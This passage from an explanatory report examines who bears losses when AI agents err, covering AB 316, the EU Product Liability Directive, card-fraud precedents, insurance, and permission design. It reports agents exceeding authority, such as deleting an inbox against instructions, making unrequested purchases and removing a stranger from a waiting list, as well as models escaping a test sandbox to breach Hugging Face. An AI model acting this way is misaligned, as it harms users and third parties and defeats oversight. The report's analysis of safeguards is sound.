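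The section doesn't make anyone liable, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and whether somebody else was also at fault. A provider could show, for example, that the user had switched off a safeguard, or that the harm would have happened anyway.

A provider could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This is uncomfortably close to the argument that the section bans, "the AI did it", which was supposed to end the discussion. But foreseeability depends on what people knew or should have known, so a provider that relies on it invites questions about its testing.

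In *AB 316*, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) said it knew of no defendant who had used the banned defence successfully, and gave Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. An amendment in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence are still allowed. The law firm Baker Botts fairly calls the ban "narrow but targeted", since it mainly prevents an already weak argument from getting stronger as agents become more autonomous.

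### The European Union's new product liability rules

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person who suffers damage has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

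The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and member states must adopt matching national laws by the same date. Some states are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet submitted its bill to parliament.

Products already on the market stay under the old 1985 directive. But a product that undergoes a *substantial modification*, including through a software update, counts as new. A provider that replaces the model inside an existing agent could therefore bring the agent under the new rules if the original risk assessment did not foresee the change and the change makes the agent more dangerous.

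A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Matthias's learning lift is almost exactly such a product. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe, so a provider could not avoid liability just by publishing its agent's failure rate.

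Several other rules help the claimant with the problems that make negligence so hard to prove:

- A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider fails to do so.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
- If the model is a defective component of the agent, the claimant can recover the whole loss from either the provider or the model developer.
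- An attack by a third party, such as a prompt injection, does not reduce the provider's liability for a defect, although the user's own carelessness can.
- Terms of service cannot exclude or limit the liability.

A provider can rebut these presumptions. It also has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, unless the member state has removed that defence.

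These are strong rights, but they cover only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. The examples below assume that a defect in the agent caused the loss.

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Books a flight the user did not ask for | No | It is a pure economic loss |
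| Permanently deletes family photos | Yes | The data had no professional use |
| Permanently deletes an inbox used for private and work email | No | Partly professional use is enough to exclude data |
| Deletes files that the user can restore free of charge | Usually no | There is no material loss |
| Sends private messages to the wrong person | No | A privacy infringement does not count by itself |
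| Turns off the heating in winter, so the pipes burst | Yes | The burst pipes damage property |

The directive's introduction lists "pure economic loss" among the harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore does not cover an unwanted booking or Fowler's eggs. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The user can still bring a claim under contract, consumer or negligence law.

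Compensation may be hard to get even for deleted data. If Yue had lived in the EU and the new rules had applied when her agent deleted her inbox, any professional use of the emails would have ruled out compensation. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That could exclude a self-installed agent like OpenClaw, though not a commercial product built on it.

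### What the EU withdrew, and what the AI Act leaves open

The EU had planned a second law for some of the remaining cases. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove causation in fault-based claims, including claims for financial loss where national law allowed them. The Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps and the case for a new European approach.

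Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports a split over whether to bring back liability rules, and quotes a Green member's remark that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Product liability already covers exploding chargers, but there is a gap for agents that do something expensive without breaking anything.

The EU's AI Act mainly imposes duties that regulators enforce, and it gives victims no general right to compensation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Act divides those duties. "Agent" is not a legal category in the Act, so an agent built on another company's model is regulated as both a model and the system around it. The model's developer has duties for the model. The system's provider has duties for the system, which are heaviest if it is high-risk, and the deployer has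 separate duties for how it uses the system. One company can have more than one of these roles.

An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but most agents that shop or manage a calendar are probably not. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers under the Act, so Andrew would have had no duties under it. A breach of the Act could still help a victim under the Product Liability Directive, because a court must presume that a product was defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the damage that occurred.

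### The proposed Reasonable Agent Standard

American negligence law has no such presumption for agents and no agreed idea of a careful design. Yao, a researcher at Stanford University, proposed one in 2026 and named it the *Reasonable Agent Standard*. It requires developers to make four commitments:

1. *Constraint verification gates.* Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and waits for the user's agreement. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
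2. *Epistemic transparency.* When someone might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. *Runtime grounding.* During long tasks, the system checks that the agent is still pursuing what the user wanted.
4. *Forensic logging.* The company that controls the records keeps evidence of prompts, tool calls and approvals in a form that reveals tampering.

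One of Yao's examples illustrates the first commitment. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. With a gate, he would have seen the sponsorship before the agent agreed to it.

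Yao compares this case to hiring an independent contractor. A client who chooses only the goal is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, but an employer who controls the methods is. Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the method, so Yao would normally place liability on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

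If an agent abandons the user's goal and pursues its own, Yao compares it instead to an employee who leaves work on personal business, which lawyers call a *frolic*. An employer isn't liable for harm done on a frolic. By analogy, the user would not be liable, and the developer would face strict product liability for a design that allowed the agent to do this.

The contractor comparison gives a stronger reason for the user not to pay than for the developer to pay. A victim can sue a careless human contractor but not an AI agent. To hold the developer liable, Yao therefore has to rely on the separate argument that a design without gates is defective, which doesn't need the comparison.

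The list of high-risk actions is also very broad, since almost any email affects a third party. An agent that asked before each one would be tiresome, and users might approve everything without reading it. Yao acknowledges this risk and wants experiments to test whether gates, uncertainty displays and checks during the task help.

The standard may also be harder for courts to apply than Yao suggests. Yao considers it practical because a judge can check whether the four features are present without evaluating the model statistically. But Operator had an approval step and still bought the eggs. Yao's wording requires the architecture to "structurally enforce" these safeguards, so a court could find that training a model to ask for approval isn't enough. The court would then need statistical evidence of how reliably the safeguard works.

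The company most likely to face a claim also controls the logs, which are the main evidence, so it has a conflict of interest. Yao argues that courts should treat missing or selective records as evidence against that company, which seems right. Supporters of strict liability would go further and not require proof of fault, so that victims don't depend on the logs at all. Yao concedes that this would compensate victims better when records are truly unavailable, and that neither good logs nor a finding of fault helps victims if the liable party can't pay.

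### The person on the waiting list

The gym case came to light in Australia, where neither California's statute nor the EU directive would apply, but a negligence claim would face much the same obstacles there. The stranger would have little trouble proving what happened, since Andrew's agent reported the removal. But losing a place on the waiting list for a gym class is an inconvenience, perhaps with a small financial cost, and a court is unlikely to find that Andrew owed a duty to protect a stranger from that.

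Breach and foreseeability would be arguable. Andrew's request was ordinary, and he tried to reverse the removal. But if he knew that the agent had already broken the gym's limit on advance bookings, he had some warning that it would ignore the rules.

A claim against the maker of the agent would face the same problem with the loss. It would also be hard to identify a provider, since Andrew may have run OpenClaw himself with another company's model. The stranger's best option is to ask the gym for help, since it can restore the place and its booking system let one customer's software cancel another's. Any legal claim against the gym would depend on its membership terms.

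The newer rules would change little. Under AB 316, Andrew could not blame the agent's autonomy, but he could still argue that nobody would have expected what it did. The stranger would recover nothing under the Product Liability Directive, because the agent caused no injury or property damage and the deleted entry was part of the gym's business data. The Reasonable Agent Standard fits much better. Removing someone was a method of reaching Andrew's goal, it affected a third party, and a gate would have required Andrew's agreement first. Whoever designed the agent without a gate would be the natural defendant, but the damages would still be close to zero.

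Suppose the agent had instead removed a patient from a clinic's waiting list, and the delay had made the patient seriously ill. The agent's conduct would be the same, but the patient would have suffered a personal injury, which both negligence law and the directive recognise. Present law therefore gives strangers a reasonable chance of compensation when an agent injures them, but very little chance when it only deprives them of something valuable.

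### California's suit against OpenAI

All these claims involve a user who gave the agent a task. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over agents that had no such user. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in July when the models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

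OpenAI built the models, set the task and ran the agents, so it can't blame a customer's careless prompt. Even in Europe, the Product Liability Directive would be a poor fit for such a case, because it compensates only natural persons and doesn't hold a manufacturer liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service.

Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on *public nuisance*, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the return of money improperly obtained, and any profits from the alleged violations. The suit is not based on negligence, so the state does not have to prove one victim's losses as a negligence claimant would.

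Much of the case concerns what OpenAI disclosed. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. Smalley (2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*) reports a further allegation that the company answered subpoenas largely with public information and "self-serving blog posts". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

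A public nuisance claim would be hard to apply to an agent that buys the wrong groceries, but the deception claim could apply to consumer agents. If a provider promises that its agent will ask before every purchase and knows that it often doesn't, an attorney general could challenge that promise as deceptive. Restitution might then cover many small losses like Fowler's $31.43, which few customers would sue over.

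## How should the loss be divided?

A loss as small as Fowler's usually stays with whoever it falls on under the rules. Most of the current rules predate agents, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no country has yet deliberately allocated liability for agents' failures. Lawmakers and card networks could still choose a better division.

The loss is hardest to divide when everyone did what they had agreed to do. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised the spending, and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman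 names five parties who might bear the loss: the user who gave an unclear instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent got better terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment firm.

### Should the user pay?

The case for making users pay is that they chose to delegate and they get the benefit. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the legal scholar Paula Dalley's view that people who choose to act through somebody else should answer for the foreseeable results. Users also know their own circumstances best, such as which weekend the family is free, and can decide which errands are worth the risk. The rule costs little to administer, because nobody has to investigate what went wrong.

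But users have little power to reduce the risk. They can write clearer instructions, but they can't retrain the model or see most of the provider's test results. Dalley's principle covers only foreseeable consequences, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software that behaves so unpredictably. If users had to pay for unforeseeable mistakes too, their main protection would be to approve every step, and then they would gain little by delegating. *The Agent Economy* (2026) makes a similar objection to putting full liability on an agent's creator or operator, who would respond by tightly limiting what it could do. Such limits would have some benefit, since they would also have stopped the egg purchase. A more serious problem with holding users liable is that the law would then blame people for failures they had little control over, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

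### Should the provider pay, whoever was at fault?

Yao cites a 2014 argument by the law professor David Vladeck that strict liability may be the only stable rule, because advanced AI so thoroughly undermines the usual assumptions about principals and their agents. A provider can spread losses across all its customers and improve the product for everyone at once. Under strict liability, the user would not have to prove what went wrong inside the agent. Kolt also points out that if liability depends on how much control a company has over its agent, the company can reduce its liability by controlling the agent less. Strict liability removes that incentive.

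The main objection to making the provider pay is *moral hazard*, people's tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. A user could ask for "some nice headphones" and return every disappointing pair at the provider's expense. Careful users would then pay higher prices as a result.

This objection is much weaker for unrequested actions. Yue had already told her agent not to act, and it is hard to see how she could have instructed it more carefully. When an allowed action serves the user badly, the quality of the instruction matters more. Strict liability therefore makes most sense for actions the user never allowed.

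Kolt proposes choosing the liable party by its ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A large provider does well on both. But the two criteria can conflict, and a rule based mainly on resources could make a card company pay for a mistake it had no way of noticing.

### The cheapest preventer

Another approach is to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Wagman suggests this for agents, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces the reasoning to Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law. A party that must bear a loss will pay for a precaution that costs less than the loss it avoids, so the law should give that incentive to the party with the best precaution available.

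Here is an invented example. Users of an agent make one million purchases a year, and 0.5% of them are wrong. Each of these 5,000 mistakes costs $60, so the total loss is $300,000. Three precautions are available:

| Precaution | Cost | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users check each purchase | $100,000 | 70%, or $210,000 | $110,000 |
| The provider adds safeguards | $40,000 | 80%, or $240,000 | $200,000 |
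| Merchants offer a cancellation window | $90,000 | 50%, or $150,000 | $60,000 |

The provider should pay in this case. It would then add the safeguards, because their cost and the remaining $60,000 of losses together come to only $100,000. Adding user checks would not be worthwhile, because they would cost another $100,000 and prevent at most $42,000 of the remaining losses.

If users had to bear the losses instead, they would check their purchases, and the total cost would be $190,000. In theory they could do better by paying the provider to add its safeguards, but the average loss of 30 cents per purchase is too small to justify negotiating a contract. Levitin (2011) similarly argues in *Private Disordering* that card fraud involves too many participants for them to bargain their way to an efficient result.

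Now suppose that most errors come from vague instructions, so the provider's safeguards prevent only 10% of the loss. They would save $30,000 but cost $40,000, a net loss of $10,000. User checks, which still have a net gain of $110,000, become the best option, so the user should pay. A provider that had to pay would skip the safeguards and add the $300,000 to its prices. Users would get their money back, but the rule would not prevent any mistakes.

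That result depends on users reading what they approve. The $100,000 comes to 10 cents per purchase, or about 18 seconds of a person's time at $20 an hour. If hurried users caught fewer than about 53% of the errors, the merchants' cancellation window would be better.

It also depends on the provider being unable to do much about vague instructions, which is doubtful because an agent can ask which weekend the user means. Kolt notes that agency law sometimes requires a legal agent to seek clarification. The provider would again be the cheapest preventer if it could cheaply make its agent ask at the right moments. A vague instruction therefore doesn't by itself show that the user should pay.

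Nobody has reliable figures like these for real agents, and a court would have to estimate them after something had gone wrong. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* raises a more basic objection. It considers it highly unlikely that any single party can prevent card losses most cheaply, because prevention takes coordination along the whole chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it. It notes that, at present, the person who approves an agent's last step can be liable while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

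### Splitting the loss by fault

Courts can divide a loss in proportion to fault. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 Colorado law divides losses this way between developers and deployers when automated decisions lead to discrimination claims.

The percentages may be less objective than they look. In some American states, a victim who bears more than half of the fault receives nothing. The same paper cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with such a cut-off were less likely to put a victim's share above 50% than juries in states without one. Jurors may be adjusting the numbers to avoid a harsh result.

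Dividing fault case by case would also cost far more than a $60 purchase is worth. For small losses, a simple rule that everyone knows in advance is better.

### The chip-card precedent

The card industry adopted such a rule for counterfeit cards. Criminals could easily copy the magnetic stripe on an older card, whereas a chip generates a unique code for each payment. Before October 2015, American card issuers generally bore the loss from counterfeit cards if the merchant had followed the networks' security rules. In a February 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, Fumiko Hayashi explains what changed:

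- If the issuer had provided a chip card but the merchant had no terminal that could read it, the merchant paid.
- If both had adopted chips, or neither had, the issuer paid.

Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block*, describe this as strict liability with a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which the issuer pays unless the merchant failed to take its own precaution. In the standard economic model, such a rule gives both sides a reason to be careful. Merchants adopt chips to avoid paying, and issuers try to reduce the losses they still bear.

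Cooper and Zywicki prefer this to forcing every merchant to upgrade. A new terminal cost roughly $500 to $1,000, and a sandwich shop that almost never saw a counterfeit card could sensibly keep its old terminal and accept the risk.

Equipment changed rapidly after the rule. Chip payments rose from less than 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The effect on fraud is much less clear. Hayashi found that counterfeit fraud on debit cards using the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015, fell to 6.6 cents in 2017, and rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. On the debit networks that traditionally require a PIN, it fell from 3.2 cents in 2015 to 1.7 cents in 2021.

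One possible reason for the poor result on the larger networks is that criminals make counterfeit cards with damaged chips, so that the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead. Fraud might also have risen further without chips. Cooper and Zywicki report that American losses from counterfeit credit cards grew from $1.65 billion in 2011 to $2.41 billion in 2013, before the change. In Britain, which introduced chips together with PINs, counterfeit losses fell from £129.7 million in 2004 to £43.4 million in 2013.

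The burden did move, and by 2021 merchants on the larger debit networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud, compared with 4.3 cents for issuers. Cardholders' legal protection had not changed, but their losses had also risen, to 2.5 cents, and Hayashi could not establish why.

Some merchants thought the change was unfair. Two retailers said they had installed the right terminals and followed the other rules but still received 88 chargebacks costing nearly $10,000 (Fortune, 2016). They claimed that the card networks had conspired to shift billions of dollars of liability, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M*. The four networks agreed to pay a total of $231.7 million, although the court had not decided whether they broke any law, according to Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related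 Chargebacks*.

Levitin warned in 2011 that powerful networks often put fraud losses on the party least likely to leave when costs rise, even if that party can do little to prevent fraud. Wagman has the same worry about the companies now writing rules for agents, since each would prefer the loss to fall on somebody else. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry*, however, argues that no outside public body is likely to know enough to design a better system. A reasonable compromise would be to let the industry choose the safeguards and have the law cap what consumers can lose. The law already does this for unauthorised card payments, and Levitin defends those caps.

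Online card payments are a closer precedent. American merchants generally bear the loss from online fraud, but the card issuer bears it if the customer confirmed their identity through 3D Secure, for example with a one-time password. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) notes that 3D Secure remains less common in the United States than in Australia, Britain and the European Union. Merchants may fear that an extra step will lose them sales. Agent providers could have the same reason to avoid approval steps, even if adding them reduced their liability.

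A similar rule for agents might make the provider pay when it can't show that the user approved a purchase, and make the merchant pay if it ignored a valid record of the user's limits. This would work well for Fowler's eggs but would do little for the holiday, because the user may have approved everything and still got the wrong hotel. Checking whether an agent used good judgement is much harder than checking whether a shop has a chip terminal.

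### Dividing responsibility by task

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a more detailed division. Their economic model is mainly about who should decide whether an agent may operate a user's account on a platform such as Amazon. They favour letting certified agents in and allowing platforms to refuse the rest. Their accompanying table allocates responsibility as follows:

| Party | Main responsibilities |
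|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the user's permission, unsafe automation under its control, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs, misleading claims of compliance, and ignoring withdrawn permission or a platform's limits on traffic |
| Platform | Excluding certified agents arbitrarily or to favour its own products, rejecting valid credentials, refusing access without logged reasons, and negligent login or interface security |
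| Account holder | Intentionally authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, using a compliant agent unlawfully, and knowingly overriding required warnings |

Independent certifiers would also be responsible for failures such as corrupt or grossly negligent reviews.

The guiding principle is that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. Zhang and Xu say that their model "does not derive a unique liability rule". The table is therefore a policy proposal that fits the model, and another division could fit it too.

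It sensibly makes the provider responsible for unrequested purchases. Users would be responsible only for deliberate or knowing misconduct, so an honest but vague instruction would not count against them. However, the provider's list doesn't clearly include poor choices the agent makes within the user's permission, so nobody in the table is plainly responsible for the hotel 40 minutes from the beach.

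### Pooling losses through insurance

Zhang and Xu suggest supporting their rules with insurance, bonds or escrow (money that a third party holds until a dispute is over). Insurance is attractive for small mistakes because nobody would have to spend more than $60 finding out who caused a $60 loss. In the invented example, charging 30 cents per purchase would cover the whole $300,000, excluding administrative costs. American Express's planned cover for agents' errors would spread losses similarly.

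However, pooling pays for mistakes without preventing them. If every provider contributed the same 30 cents, a careless one would have no reason to improve. An insurer can charge careless providers more, but only if it knows how often each agent fails.

*The Agent Economy* proposes compulsory insurance in which the insurer pays the victim first, then recovers the money from whoever was liable, such as the agent's operator or auditor. The insurer could also draw on a deposit backing the agent, which would have to be larger for an agent with a poor record. Somebody would still have to decide who was at fault, but the victim would not have to wait for that decision, and the dispute would be left to companies, which can better afford it.

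The paper recommends starting with operator liability and gradually moving towards insurance and deposits. This order makes sense because insurers need to know which losses their customers are liable for. Wagman likewise argues that allocating liability clearly creates a market for insurance, since insurers can price a risk once it is clear who bears it.

The market for insuring AI agents is at an early stage. Insurers are increasingly excluding AI from ordinary policies, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk. This could help prevent losses as well as compensate for them, though it would also let the insurer see a great deal of its customers' business.

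In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate AI policy for small and medium-sized American businesses. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy covers a firm's own losses as well as claims by others. It applies when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope or acts without required approval, among other failures, so it covers most unrequested actions. *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes the customers as businesses that deploy agents to act on their behalf. A shop could insure itself against an agent that orders too much stock, but the policy would not help a consumer like Fowler.

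Older cyber policies may not cover losses caused by agents. Insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack and when they should pay, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes how agents are unsettling those definitions. If an agent deletes its owner's inbox, for example, that may not count as a hack, because the owner logged the agent in.

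### Does the agent owe the user loyalty?

All of these rules work better if the provider wants its agent to choose well for the user, but a provider that earns money from merchants may have other priorities. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no cut of purchases when it launched ChatGPT Wallet, but that business models change. If a provider later earned commissions, its agent might choose the distant hotel because that hotel paid more, and the user would see only a booking within the budget.

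Wagman therefore wants consumer agents to be subject to a *duty of loyalty*, with enforceable standards for whose interests they serve, how providers disclose paid influence, and how others can verify that an agent followed its instructions. Wagman also runs a company in this field, Integria AI, which is a reason for caution, especially about the call for independent verification.

Agency law already has detailed rules on loyalty. As Kolt summarises them, a legal agent may not:

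- profit from transactions made for the principal;
- support the other side in those transactions;
- compete with the principal or help the principal's competitors;
- use the principal's property or confidential information for its own or someone else's purposes.

If these rules applied to a provider, it would at least have to tell the user about any commission and get their agreement, and it could not let the commission influence the choice of hotel. It also could not tell the hotel that the user was willing to pay $300 a night, or use the family's travel plans for advertising without permission. Kolt also raises the problem of two agents from the same company negotiating a price with each other, one for the buyer and one for the seller.

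Disclosure alone may achieve little if every purchase comes with the same notice that the provider "may earn a commission". Kolt discusses a stronger option, a presumption of disloyalty, under which the agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. In practice the provider would have to supply that explanation, which seems fair, since the provider knows who paid it and the user doesn't.

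It is less clear whether *fiduciary law*, the law on people who must put someone else's interests first, fits AI agents. Fiduciary law developed mainly to control human self-interest, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. This difference matters less if the duty falls on the provider, which has commercial interests and can pay a fine.

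A harder problem is that a provider serves many users whose interests can conflict, for example when two of them want the last seat on a flight. Fiduciary law sometimes resolves such conflicts through everyone's consent, which Kolt considers impractical for a popular system. Kolt quotes Lina Khan and David Pozen's warning that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction".

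Complete loyalty to the user would not be desirable anyway, because an agent can serve its user by harming others, as Andrew's did when it removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list. Kolt argues that agents should consider a wider range of interests, but leaves open whose interests and how to weigh them.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this difficulty. The law could ban providers from taking secret payments from merchants or using a customer's information against that customer, without having to define the customer's best interests. An auditor could check a provider's contracts and payments for breaches. The remedy could also be simple. A disloyal provider could have to give up its commission, just as a disloyal legal agent normally has to give up the profit.

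Even this duty would not help the family if the provider had taken no commission and its agent had misread the dates. They would still have flights for the wrong weekend, and somebody would have to pay for them.

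## How can design keep an agent within what the user allowed?

A safeguard in the agent might have prevented it from booking the family's flights for the wrong weekend, whereas a rule about who pays can at best compensate them afterwards. Designers can add safeguards at every stage, from when the user types a request to when they want the agent to stop.

### Why an instruction is not an enforced limit

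Summer Yue's instruction not to act until she said so was just text the model read, along with her emails. It made deletions less likely but could not prevent them, because no other software checked for her agreement before a deletion went through. Once compaction had removed the instruction, no safeguard remained against deletions she hadn't approved.

Software outside the model enforces an agent's limits by checking each tool call the model proposes against a rule before carrying it out. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent states that permission rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do, but not what the software allows. A user can write rules that allow a tool, block it or require the user's approval first, and a block overrides the other two.

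A rule in the agent's settings stays the same even if the agent loses part of its instructions or reads an injected command, as long as the agent can't edit those settings. But the rule covers only the actions it describes. If it blocks one deletion command, the agent may still write a script that deletes the same files.

### Turning a request into explicit limits

Somebody has to write a limit before software can enforce it. The agent can draft the limits from the user's request and ask the user to confirm them. For Andrew's gym class, the draft might let the agent read the timetable, book any morning class the gym has opened, and join a waiting list. The agent would need his agreement to pay for anything, and everything else would be forbidden.

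That last condition matters most. Andrew would never have thought to forbid his agent from removing a stranger, but he wouldn't need to forbid that if the limits listed what the agent may do.

Wagman wants limits to record the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept, and when the agent must ask them first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have given the family a chance to notice the wrong weekend. Wagman says that in practice, permissions still centre on price, timing and product details.

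The limits an agent drafts for a task can easily be wrong. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that the authority estimated for a task can be too narrow or too broad. The agent keeps stopping if the estimate is too narrow, and the user may confirm a permission they never meant to give if it is too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated prompt may request more authority than the task needs, so the agent should draft the limits before it reads any outside pages.

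Limits that the user has confirmed mainly prevent actions the user didn't request, including those caused by injected commands. An action within those limits can still serve the user badly if the user didn't think to include a relevant condition, such as two hours between flights. Other people are safe only if no permitted action can hurt them.

### Giving the agent only the access it needs

An agent can't break a limit if it lacks the means. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed the principle of *least privilege*, which holds that every program should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *SkillScope* (2026) applies this principle to each task an agent performs. In its example, an agent has an add-on that can analyse a software project, collect information about the user's computer and send a report to a server.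 Sending the report is fine if the user asks for all of this, but if the user wants only a local summary of risky changes, the add-on has more access than the task needs.

Companies usually grant staff access by role, because adjusting each person's permissions for every task would be impractical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is practical for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and software can use that text to work out which permissions each task needs. It also argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. But an agent that can search a user's whole computer may find a saved password that nobody meant to give it.

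*Authorization Architectures* applies least privilege at five levels. For an agent that sorts an inbox, they might work like this:

- *Tools:* the agent can read and label emails but has no tool for deleting them.
- *Steps:* it can use the labelling tool only when the current step requires it.
- *Arguments:* it can label newsletters but not messages from the user's lawyer.
- *Data:* it receives senders and subject lines without the full messages.
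- *Delegation:* a second agent that it calls on for help can open only one folder.

The first level would have been enough for Yue, because her agent only needed to read her mail to suggest what to delete. According to Anthropic's documentation, blocking an entire tool in Claude Code removes it from the model's context.

Websites often make it difficult to limit an agent because one login gives access to everything. Fowler's agent needed his grocery account to find the final price with fees, and the same account let it pay. To prevent this, a store would have to offer a login that can fill a cart but not check out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that fine-grained permission control is still uncommon in agents, and that users tend to grant too much access when asked.

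Least privilege is the best protection against prompt injection, because an attacker can't use a tool the agent doesn't have. It can also protect outsiders, but sometimes only if the business the agent is dealing with applies it. The gym's booking system, for example, should never have let one customer's software cancel another customer's place. Restricting access doesn't stop an agent from making a bad choice among the options it is permitted.

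### Spending caps and merchant restrictions

In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced an arrangement for agents to pay with Visa cards within limits the buyer sets. These include spending caps, merchant category restrictions, and approval requirements (Visa, 2026). Visa says its payment network enforces these limits and replaces the card details with a token tied to a specific agent and use. A model that ignored its instructions would therefore still be unable to make a payment that broke the limits.

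Visa and OpenAI made the announcement well before they had a product. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that the companies didn't yet know what users would see. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* found no launch date and quoted Visa's warning that the final version "may not contain all of the features described".

A $10 cap would have stopped Fowler's $31.43 order, and so would a restriction to Mercato, where Operator first found eggs. But a cap on each purchase isn't enough by itself. With a limit of $150 per purchase, an agent could buy five pairs of headphones at $140 each, so the user also needs a cap on the total for the task or the month.

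Card limits also restrain only payments. No card network could have stopped Sebastian Heyneman's agent from promising to pay for a sponsorship in Davos.

Spending caps limit the loss from an unrequested purchase, whether the agent made a mistake or followed an injected command. They don't protect third parties, such as a stranger on a waiting list, or protect the user from the agent's poor judgement below the cap. For example, Wagman's family lost their holiday without exceeding their $5,000 budget.

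### Approval steps and ChatGPT Wallet

Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often in AuthorizationBench, although the benchmark couldn't show that asking was the reason. A designer still has to decide when an agent must ask. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common method that sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Software then blocks the most dangerous actions, automatically allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

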